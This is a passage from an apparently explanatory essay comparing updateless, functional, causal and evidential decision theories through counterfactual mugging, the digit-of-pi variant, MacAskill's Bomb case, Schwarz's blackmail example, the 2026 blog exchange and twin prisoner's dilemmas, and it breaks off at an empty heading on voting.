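One argument for paying appeals to consistency over time. An agent that expects to meet problems like Omega's can't list them all in advance, so it makes a single general commitment to act, from now on, as it would have committed itself to act if it had known about each problem. An agent that starts with theory X and does this becomes "Son of X". The argument is strong, but it gives no reason to pay to an agent that meets Omega before making the commitment, and so is "born into" the problem. What Son of X does can also depend on X. Suppose Omega made its prediction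 first, the agent then committed itself, and Omega now asks for the money. Son of CDT refuses, because its commitment can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT can still justify paying, because becoming updateless was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

Some people think consistency is a reason to pay even without a commitment. One of Nesov's commenters imagined the coin landing heads and Omega apologising for not handing over $10,000, because its simulation of the agent had refused to pay. The agent would then wish it had been a payer. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the commenter argued, the agent should want to be a payer now, and anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens should do X when Y happens. Another commenter objected that the results are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and paying can't improve the agent's chances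 of anything. The argument won't persuade a causal theorist, because its last step infers what it is rational to do from what sort of person it is good to be, and Parfit rejected that inference.

A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. An updateless agent ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands, and a causal agent always gets nothing, so nobody can dismiss the gain as belonging to an outcome that didn't occur. But this version also gives the agent a selfish reason to pay. If the agent expects to choose the same way after heads as after tails, paying is evidence of a favourable prediction, and so of receiving $10,000 in the actual world. This resembles the reasoning for cooperating with an exact twin. It doesn't apply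 to Nesov's original game, where paying neither causes nor indicates any gain in the actual world. Someone can therefore consistently pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in the original.

A more direct answer to the complaint is that the agent may care about the outcome where the coin landed heads, perhaps because it thinks that outcome is real somewhere. Paying the $100 then secures something it values, even if it never promised to pay. This can work for an agent born into the problem, and an evidential agent with such concerns would pay without becoming updateless. It doesn't work for an orthodox causal agent, because its payment has no causal influence on the other world. It also makes the choice depend on the agent's values, as in the case of the survivor on the island who keeps a secret promise because promise-keeping matters to him. The argument gives someone who doesn't care about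 what would have happened no reason to start caring.

The agent might also wonder whether it is a simulation that Omega is running to make the prediction. If so, paying could earn the real agent $10,000. This possibility can give even a causal agent a reason to pay, without any commitment, but it depends on implicitly dropping the assumption that Omega is telling the truth about the coin.

Finally, someone might adopt UDT because every alternative gives an unacceptable answer in some case. *Disentangling four motivations* attributes most of this argument's force to the trouble other theories have with self-locating uncertainty. Some combinations of these theories with rules for estimating one's location lead an agent to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. This answers the complaint only indirectly, because it gives the agent a reason to follow UDT in general but doesn't explain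 why this particular $100 is well spent.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would have handed over $100 had it been even. Someone who hasn't looked up the digit might consider odd and even equally likely, which gives the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise.

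Omega's prediction is harder to explain in this version. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5. To decide whether to reward an agent in a game about that digit, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. If Omega ran the agent's program unchanged, the program might calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the step that tests the digit with the answer "even" and runs the rest of the program.

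A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could determine what an agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that such questions have no objective answer, so Omega's prediction would depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree, because a person's knowledge of one remote digit is isolated, while the knowledge that 1 is odd is used throughout their thinking and is much harder to remove. The commenter also pointed out that the problem disappears if Omega predicts what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega then only has to run the agent on that input.

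*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an agent that can calculate the digit before it decides. Paying $100 after proving that the digit is even seems uncomfortably like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. But the post also gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a successor program that will play this game for the AI's benefit, using the millionth digit. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked. Choosing "pay" amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that considers the two equally likely will take it. If the AI wants the successor to agree with this reasoning, the successor must keep giving both possibilities equal weight even after it has seen the proof. The AI would need a permanent "logical prior",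 a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that no later calculation changes.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a more general form of the successor problem. They look for conditions under which an agent keeps its properties over time, and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

People discussing the 2012 post found ways to resist its conclusion. One argued that if the digit is odd, nobody can verify that it is even, so there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying it. Another noted that a false premise implies anything, so Omega could prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and proposed that Omega believe whichever has the shorter proof. A third asked why an agent should lose $10,000 because the digit happens to have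 a very short proof. The reply was that a mathematical fact may work as a coin only if it is harder to settle than the agent's own behaviour. An agent that could see the answer while planning would never have taken the bet, so on this view it does not have to pay when the fact is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

Most of the reasons for paying Omega no longer apply when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as the value of a digit. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that the digit is the same in every possible world, and calls it nonsensical to care about what happens in impossible ones. Presumably nobody can simulate an agent in an impossible world either, though a simulator might fool an agent about the digit. An agent that committed to paying before learning the digit still has a reason to pay. The post concludes that there may be no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts that an agent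 knew from the start.

### When to fix the prior

A version of this problem already exists for the ordinary coin. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. Omega tells the agent, in the same speech, that the coin was fair and that it landed tails. To get 4,950, the agent has to use the first statement in setting up the problem and leave out the second.

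Let h be the prior probability of tails. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy when 10,000(1 − h) is greater than 100h, or when h is below about 0.990. If an agent fixes its prior after hearing that the coin landed tails, h is 1, so it refuses, which is the best policy given that prior. CDT requires only the agent's current beliefs, while UDT also requires the beliefs that the agent held, or would have held, at some earlier point, and UDT's definition doesn't specify which point.

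The prior also has to cover beings whom the agent never meets. One of Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability that No-mega turns up instead of Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A causal agent can ignore No-mega once Omega arrives, but an updateless agent can't, because its answer to Omega also determines what No-mega would have given it. Other commenters replied that No-mega is no more likely than an opposite being who rewards anyone who would have paid Omega, so the two cancel out. They may be right, but whether the two are equally likely is also a judgement about the prior.

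Fixing the prior early lets an agent profit from more of these bets, but it also makes the agent act on less knowledge. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi helps someone answer a quiz question about it, and most knowledge has more important uses. But if the agent lets its reply to Omega depend on the digit, it loses the advantage of having been willing to pay. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. There are many ways to update on some facts and not others, and nobody has found a general rule for choosing among them.

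By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai suggested that this line of work had mainly replaced one large open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT, with a list of them. One is logical updatelessness, because it isn't clear how to make the obvious version work. Another is indexical values, which refer to the person who holds them, such as wanting money for oneself. UDT's utility function can't represent them, but a person who has just seen tails may well want the $100 for the person they are, not for the person they would have been if the coin had landed heads. UDT also assumes that the agent can read its own source code and so reason precisely about what else depends on its choice. People can't do that, so it is unclear how they should estimate q.

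In the discussion that followed, another researcher defended a rival theory, and Dai wrote that it would be unsatisfying if the theory's choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. The researcher replied that priors are clearly subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that the prior makes likely, and no prior is best in every universe. If so, two updateless agents could give Omega different answers without either making a mistake.

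### Agents that are only partly updateless

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) explores a middle course for agents that have not thought of some of the relevant possibilities. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior and switches to the plan that looks best on the revised prior, but it still doesn't update on how the coin landed. For example, an agent might settle on paying Omega before it has imagined No-mega. If it later hears of No-mega and decides that it should have given this possibility a prior probability of 0.4, it stops paying.

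This openness can let an adversary exploit the agent by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness is growing can't in general be both optimal *ex ante* and safe from such exploitation. They define a version of open-minded updatelessness for each property and prefer the one that is optimal *ex ante*, even though others can sometimes exploit it. They do not go into detail on how the agent should set its prior at each stage. According to a comment under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on what makes a prior reasonable.

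Demski's essay opens with a case that makes keeping a fixed prior seem unreasonable. An updateless agent pays Omega $100. A week later, Omega returns with the same request and explains that it is still using last week's coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so paying looks as good as it did the first time. If Omega keeps coming back on the same terms, the agent will have paid $5,200 after a year for a toss that it knows it lost. The agent would have paid even if it had foreseen all these requests, because a policy of paying every week for a year has an average value of $257,400 before the toss. Anyone who thinks the agent should stop at some point has to hold that it should eventually give up its initial even odds.

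Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes an agent that divides its prior into several hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. The proposal was prompted partly by the question of how a superintelligent machine could be updateless and still learn what people value. If the negotiation fails, the agent acts as an ordinary updating agent would. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

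Whether such an agent pays Omega depends on how it divides the prior. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, and the agent pays, as UDT recommends. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads and loses $100 under tails. The fallback is better than paying under tails, so no bargain is possible and the agent keeps its $100. In the symmetrical game, where Omega asks for money after either result, always paying gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses.

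## The last person in the universe and the bomb

Paying Omega after a lost coin toss costs an agent $100. In Bomb, a case MacAskill described in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent that reasons similarly dies.

You are the last person in the universe. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would choose. Her rule was to put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, and you know that you will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted.

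Because the agent is the last person in the universe, nobody else will see the choice or find traces of it, so later trust, reputation and repetition can't matter. Nobody else's welfare is at stake, and the agent has made no promise.

CDT recommends Right, because taking Left would cause a painful death, while taking Right costs $100. EDT agrees, because once you have seen the bomb, taking Left would be evidence that you will die painfully. FDT, as MacAskill reads it, recommends Left. If your decision procedure had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, the box would have been empty, and you would have saved $100. UDT also recommends Left, provided the simulated person saw what you see.

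### What the simulated person saw

A commenter under MacAskill's essay noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw in the Left box. If the simulated person saw an empty box, the predictor would almost always predict Left and leave out the bomb, because anyone would take a free, harmless box. An agent who nevertheless finds a bomb is facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes, and the agent's policy for that situation had no influence on the prediction. UDT then recommends Right, as the other theories do. The theories disagree only if the simulated person saw a bomb.

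*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) points out a further problem with the note. An accurate simulation would have to include it, so the predictor must have written it before she knew the result, and it therefore can't carry any information about the bomb. The post proposes that she work out how the agent would respond to the note, then leave both note and bomb if the agent would take Right, and neither if it would take Left.

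Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrote the case to remove both problems. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The Right box now sprays your living room with glitter, which takes hours to clean up. This also helps, because it isn't obvious what $100 is worth to the last person in the universe. The new wording clarifies the question but doesn't make Left look any better to someone who can see the bomb. From here on, Bomb means the version in which Omega predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb, but it keeps the $100 fee for the arithmetic.

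### The sum before the prediction

Let D be the amount, in dollars, at which the agent values not burning to death. Let a be the probability of finding a bomb for an agent whose policy is to take Left on seeing one, and b the probability for an agent whose policy is to take Right. Either agent takes Left for nothing if it is empty. The expected losses are

take Left: a · D

take Right: b · 100

The Left policy is better *ex ante* when D is less than 100 · b/a. In MacAskill's case, a is 10^−24 and b is almost exactly 1, so the threshold is about $10^26.

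If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the hitchhiker's survival, the Left policy loses 10^−18 dollars on average and the Right policy loses almost $100. If the agent valued its life a trillion times more, the Left policy would still lose only a millionth of a dollar on average.

UDT does not recommend Left to everyone, though. Some people think that no number of small savings could make up for a risk of burning to death, and for them D has no upper limit. Another commenter under MacAskill's essay imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning whoever presses it to death, and thought most people wouldn't press it. Pressing it is worthwhile only if D is below about $10^26, which is also the threshold for taking Left in Bomb. So UDT recommends Right to anyone whose values really justify leaving the button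 alone.

The commenter attributed this reluctance to a bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The Left policy is then better if the predictor errs less than one time in 11. But an agent who finds the fine in Left still has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100, and UDT still recommends losing $1,000. Losing $1,000 is much less horrible than burning, but just as clearly the worse option for someone who can see into the box.

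### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill based his objection on a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He regarded this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, because someone who knows exactly what each option will bring doesn't need expected utilities. He answered the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a person gives probability 1 to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

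An agent who chooses its policy *ex ante* usually satisfies this principle. MacAskill suggested otherwise with an example in which you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. If the right choice maximizes expected utility on your prior, it seems you should eat the avocado. Demski replied in the comments that a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose your prior probability of preferring avocado was 70%, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. The policy "always eat avocado" has an expected utility of 0.7, and "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" has an expected utility of 1, so UDT recommends hummus.

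Bomb is different because the agent's policy affects how likely it is to see a bomb. When you taste sandwiches, the chance of discovering that you prefer hummus doesn't depend on what you would do after discovering it. You can therefore consider each observation separately, as in the proof that UDT and CDT usually agree, and the best policy prescribes the best act for each. In Bomb, the probability of seeing the bomb is 10^−24 under one policy and nearly 1 under the other. A policy that prescribes a terrible act when the agent sees the bomb can still be the best policy, because it makes seeing the bomb so rare.

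Guaranteed Payoffs rules out much more than choosing to burn to death. Several commenters noted that the rescued hitchhiker also knows where he is and what paying will cost, so the principle requires him to keep the $1,000. The LessWrong user Vaniver described a predictor that offers a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against your $1. Either side can back out after losing, and the predictor will pay only if it predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. The bet is worth 50 cents on average to someone who pays. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would back out after losing, so the predictor never pays them.

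Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has therefore already given up the principle, and needs another reason to reject Left in Bomb. One possible reason is that an agent disposed to take Left who finds a bomb there has gained nothing from its policy, unlike the hitchhiker, because the predictor mistook it for one who would take Right. Many people may care about this difference, but UDT can't take it into account, since its calculation has no term for whether the agent has already benefited from a policy. MacAskill has a simpler answer, because he, like Parfit, evaluates acts and dispositions separately, and so need not think that the hitchhiker should pay.

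### A situation that almost never comes up

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that an agent who would take Left finds an empty box and keeps its money in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The post quotes Vaniver, who compared critics of FDT to people who call the passengers on a crashed plane morons for having boarded it. Demski compared them to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favour, then complains that the bet no longer looks rational.

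Neither comparison fits the agent in Bomb, who knows before choosing that the bomb is in Left. The passengers boarded before they knew about the crash, and the gambler bet before the dice fell. An agent who takes Left is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards anyway because boarding planes is generally a good policy. Defenders of FDT can answer that the agent's willingness to take Left greatly affects which boxes contain bombs, while the passenger's willingness to board doesn't affect which planes crash. That difference is real, but it concerns how the bomb got there, and the agent still knows what will happen if it takes Left.

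The reply would be stronger if the predictor were perfect. An agent certain to take Left on seeing a bomb could then never see one, because the prediction would have to be wrong. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, gets its title from this idea. MacAskill's tiny error rate blocks the argument, because being a left-taker then makes the bad outcome extremely unlikely but not impossible.

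Demski also argued that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of getting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure starts before the prediction, so the case where an agent takes Left and finds a bomb gets only a trillion-trillionth of the weight. If MacAskill had said only that Left will burn you and Right will cost you $100, CDT and EDT would still recommend Right, and UDT would too, because there would be no other outcomes to consider. In game theory terms, UDT selects the strategy that is best from the start of the game, while CDT requires a strategy that remains best from every point in the game, including points that the strategy makes almost unreachable.

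So Demski's reply requires the agent to keep judging its choice from the standpoint it had at the start of the game, even after learning how the game went. MacAskill thought the best theory to have depends on what one knows. If his daughter faced boxes that a long-dead predictor had filled, he would hope she followed CDT if he knew what was in them and EDT or FDT otherwise. The 2021 *Defense* disagrees on the grounds that a good decision theory should do well in all fair circumstances, but that argument would probably not persuade a parent who could see the bomb.

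Some commenters on the *Defense* questioned whether the scene has to be real. One argued that an agent's policy covers what it would do on seeing a bomb even if it never sees one, so the story may describe only what the predictor imagines. Another answered that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. The first view suggests that the agent might itself be the simulation, and then taking Left could save someone else $100. An agent that is sure it is the real person can't use that argument, and the rarity of the situation doesn't help it either.

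### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz made much the same complaint a year earlier in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper although he recommended major revisions. In his example, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about something you did that would ruin you if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz called this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

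In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer made enough mistakes and the demand was small enough. Suppose the demand is $1 and ruin would cost you R dollars. By the formula for Bomb, refusing is the better policy when R is less than b/a, where b and a are here the chances that a payer and a refuser get blackmailed. If R is $100,000, payers must be more than 100,000 times as likely as refusers to receive the threat. Schwarz replied, correctly, that his objection needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough, though hardly any real blackmailer would be that reliable.

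Schwarz conceded that neither side could prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents do better, but he thought this depends on how one measures success. The same is true of Bomb:

| Agents compared | Those who would take Right | Those who would take Left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the predictor is about to assess | Almost all lose $100 | Almost all lose nothing, and one in 10^24 burns |
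| Everyone looking at a bomb | All lose $100 | All burn |

Defenders of FDT compare agents as in the first row. Schwarz thought it somewhat better to compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and this comparison favours CDT. Each side can say that its agents get more of what they want, so this argument doesn't settle what to do about the bomb.

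### The exchange of 2026

On 29 June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reopened the dispute with the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He had already argued about it with the LessWrong user Heighn in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023). The new essay describes taking Left as setting yourself on fire for no benefit. Some defenders of FDT had called this description unfair, because being disposed to take Left is beneficial. Bentham's Bulldog answered that when you choose, you know the act will bring you no benefit.

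The essay adds its own case, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to see whether you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit 30 years after waking. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would, and her predictions are 99.9% accurate. You wake up, and 30 years go by. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy to cut off your leg to make waking up more likely, since you are already awake.

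This is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker than to Bomb, because you have already benefited from being willing to cut off your leg. If waking has value V and losing the leg has disvalue L, the policy of cutting has expected value 0.999(V − L) and the policy of refusing has expected value 0.001V. Cutting is better *ex ante* unless L is more than about 99.9% of V. People who would pay the driver $1,000 may still balk at cutting off the leg. The two cases have the same structure, but the driver gets the money, while nobody gains anything from your losing the leg.

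Bentham's Bulldog also argued that almost every expert rejects FDT. The essay at first counted one academic supporter, Ben Levinstein, who had presented the theory with Soares in a philosophy journal (Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 2020). According to a correction, Levinstein doesn't hold the view, so the count fell to zero. *Pragmatic FDT*, which appeared on 3 July, quotes the uncorrected count of one, and its writer asked to be added to it as "just barely" a published academic decision theorist.

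*Pragmatic FDT* compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to release it, but loses out if the company refuses, so the criminal attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company with a policy of refusing will almost never be attacked, but it will lose its data in the one case in a trillion trillion where the criminal misjudges it. According to the post, critics of FDT judge the one bad outcome while defenders judge the whole policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which is right.

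The comparison makes Left easier to understand, but it reintroduces deterrence, which MacAskill removed. A real company that refuses to pay may discourage later attacks on itself and others, and that benefit counts under CDT. The last person in the universe has nobody to discourage. If the company were also alone and the criminal long dead, paying $100 to recover the data would look as sensible as taking Right.

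Another reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), suggests scoring each theory on every problem it might face, weighted by how much each problem matters. Problems that reward or punish agents simply for their decision theory would cancel out, since anyone can invent one in favour of any theory. This deals with another of Bentham's Bulldog's examples, a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, but not with Bomb, where the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whatever theory leads it to do so. The score also depends on whether the problem is described as "a predictor is about to assess you" or "you are looking at a bomb", which is what the two sides disagree about.

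Schmied's post of 8 July tries to reconcile them by giving up the claim that taking Left is rational. Someone who has already made a general commitment, as Son of X did in the case of Omega's coin, may take Left out of loyalty to their past self. Schmied imagines this person weeping, cursing Omega and reaching for the Right box before deciding that bad luck doesn't excuse betrayal. This explains how someone could bring themselves to take Left, but a causal theorist can admire their loyalty and still think the choice is a terrible mistake.

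### If the predictor was only guessing

Suppose the predictor had tossed a coin to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. Left would then contain a bomb half the time under either policy, so b/a would be 1, and the Left policy would be better only if the agent would rather burn than lose $100. The comparison is the same under CDT. A coin biased towards a bomb 99 times in 100 would give the same result, because the agent's policy wouldn't affect how it landed.

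| How the predictor decides | Chance of a bomb for a left-taker | Chance of a bomb for a right-taker | UDT recommends Left if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | $100 |
| Judges character, with 90% accuracy | 10% | 90% | $900 |
| Errs once in a million | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | about $100 million |
| Errs once in a trillion trillion | 10^−24 | almost 100% | about $10^26 |

Unlike the driver in the desert, this predictor must be extraordinarily accurate for UDT to recommend Left, because taking Left saves the agent only $100 if the prediction is right and kills it if the prediction is wrong. People who predict others' choices from their faces or past behaviour are not nearly that accurate.

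A predictor can also be accurate even if the agent's policy doesn't affect her prediction. MacAskill imagined one who knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If she put bombs in Left for everyone English, an English agent would find one whatever its policy, and FDT would recommend Right. Both the 2021 *Defense* and *Pragmatic FDT* accept this kind of result for Newcomb's problem. MacAskill thought it undermined the theory's original appeal, since the intuition for leaving the $1,000 behind never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also doubted that there is always a fact about whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent. But if the agent's policy doesn't affect the prediction, the objection that FDT recommends Left in Bomb no longer applies.

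Now suppose there never was a predictor, and some malicious person left the bomb and forged the note. If the agent knows this, both theories recommend Right. But if the agent's prior gave no probability to a forgery, UDT still recommends Left because it evaluates choices using that prior, and the agent burns to death.

A little doubt in the prior is enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent starts with a one in a billion suspicion that the predictor is a hoax and the bomb will be there regardless. The chance of a bomb for a left-taker is then about one in a billion, a million billion times the predictor's error rate, and the threshold falls from $10^26 to about $100 billion. With a one in a million suspicion, it falls to about $100 million. Schmied remarks in a footnote that anyone who seemed to be in this situation should wonder whether they had gone mad. An updateless agent that had allowed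 for that possibility from the start might well pay the $100.

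## Choosing in parallel with copies and like-minded strangers

The predictor in Bomb ran the agent's decision procedure once, to make a forecast, and had nothing at stake herself. The next case replaces her with a second agent that runs the same procedure and has something to win. Someone makes an exact copy of a selfish agent and moves it so far away that no signal can pass between the two until both have chosen. They sit in identical rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The copy can eventually work out from its own prize what the agent did, but the two will never deal with each other again, so neither can reward or punish the other.

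These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate. A causal agent compares

defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

cooperate: 3p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, so the causal agent defects whatever it expects the copy to do. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1. An updateless agent treats its policy as determining the choice in both rooms, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) likewise concludes that a selfish agent following UDT cooperates, even if it does not care about the copy.

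Under updateless reasoning, an agent can in practice choose what a distant copy of itself does, although nothing travels between them. If the agent raises its left hand, the copy raises its left hand too, light years away. Even if someone offered the agent a fortune to do one thing the copy doesn't do, it would fail. If it planned to cooperate until the last second and then switch, the copy would make the same plan and switch at the same time.

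A causal theorist can accept all this and still say that the agent should defect, because its act doesn't affect the copy's choice and defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does. But suppose the agent knows itself well and is 99% sure that the copy will defect. Causal theory then values cooperating at 0.03 and defecting at 1.04, even though the agent knows that it will get 3 if it cooperates. The value of 0.03 is so low because it gives 99% weight to the agent cooperating while the copy defects, which the agent knows won't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares note that David Lewis showed in 1979 that the dilemma with a twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which the box that may hold $1,000,000 is closed. Anyone who takes both boxes for causal reasons should therefore also defect against a copy.

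The disagreement disappears if the agent cares about the copy as much as about itself. Cooperating raises the sum of their prizes from 5 to 6 if the copy cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if it defects, so such an agent also cooperates under causal decision theory.

### When the match is imperfect

The two agents can have different memories and tastes, as long as they make this particular choice by the same process. They don't need a shared history either. The two matching calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would still agree even if humans built one and the other came from aliens on the far side of the universe who had discovered arithmetic independently.

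Let m be the probability that the other agent's choice would match the first agent's, whichever choice the first agent made. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 5/7 (about 0.71). *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. With the payoffs here, cooperating would be worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

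A high rate of agreement is not enough for UDT to recommend cooperating. Two people who each cooperate nine times out of ten, for unrelated reasons, will make the same choice 82% of the time, but neither person's choice depends on the other's, so UDT recommends defecting. The value of cooperating also depends on what the other agent does when it doesn't match. Against someone who tosses a coin to decide between following UDT and following CDT, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1, because that person always defects when following CDT. Against a committed causal theorist, cooperating earns nothing. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) calls it foolish to cooperate with such a person, who would not cooperate in return.

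### A threshold that no single act crosses

Ordinary people have no copies, but many may reach some decisions in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people live around a lake, and each can dump a load of waste in it at night without anyone ever finding out. Each person who dumps saves 1. The lake can absorb up to 499 loads, but 500 or more will poison it, at a total cost of 5,000 shared equally. You are one of 600 residents who decide in the same way, and the other 400 decide independently of your group.

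A resident who follows CDT asks whether her own load could poison the lake, which would happen only if exactly 499 others dumped. The 599 who think like her either all dump or all refrain, so the number of other dumpers is either at least 599 or at most 400, and never 499. Dumping therefore gains her 1 and harms nobody, so CDT recommends it even if she cares about every resident as much as herself.

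An updateless resident compares the two policies the 600 could share. If they all dump, they save 600 in total but poison the lake, for a net loss of 4,400. If they all refrain, the lake is safe whatever the other 400 do, so she refrains. A selfish updateless resident also refrains, because dumping would save her only 1 and her share of the damage would be 5.

The dependence between residents' choices that influences the updateless resident also makes each act less important. If the other 999 residents each tossed a coin to decide whether to dump, there would be about a 2.5% chance that exactly 499 of them dumped. One more load would then do an expected 126 units of harm, and a causal altruist would refrain. She dumps only when her neighbours are predictable enough, or similar enough to one another, that the number who dump is unlikely to be exactly 499.

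Under UDT, whether to dump depends on how many people share the policy. For a resident who counts everyone's costs and benefits, the table shows when a group of a given size should refrain from dumping.

| People who decide alike | Number of other dumpers at which the group decides the outcome | Group refrains if the chance of this is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 450 to 499 | 1% |
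| 200 | 300 to 499 | 4% |
| 600 | Any number | 12% |

A causal altruist always uses the top row. For the group of 600 the chance is 100%, so refraining easily beats dumping.

The 600 can do better than refraining completely. If they know that the other 400 never dump, each could roll dice and dump with a probability of 70%. About 420 would then dump, so the total would almost certainly stay below 500 and the lake would still be protected. UDT recommends this policy over refraining completely, much as Smart eventually allowed his gardeners a small chance of watering in a drought.

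### Where correlation changes nothing

Many harms have no threshold. Suppose each load does 5 units of harm however many others there are. A causal altruist compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 5, an updateless altruist in the group of 600 compares a gain of 600 with a loss of 3,000, and both refrain. If each load did only half a unit of harm, both would dump. The number of people who decide alike multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it can't change which is larger.

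A selfish resident is different because her own saving is not multiplied. Each load does 5 units of harm spread over 1,000 people, so her load harms her by 0.005 units, and CDT recommends dumping. Under UDT, the shared policy harms her 600 times as much, or 3 units, so she refrains. Correlated choices can make selfish people act as though they cared about others, but they give people who already care about everyone a new reason only when the effects of their acts interact.

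Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gets a related result from a model in which the agents' contributions to one another add up. If an agent is certain that all the others share its values and circumstances, the agents have nothing to gain from trade, because each is already doing what is best by those values.

When effects do interact, correlation can also be a reason to give less. If a charity can use only $100,000 and 10,000 donors decide alike, a policy of secretly sending $100 each wastes $900,000, since $10 each would be enough.

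### Voting and free riding

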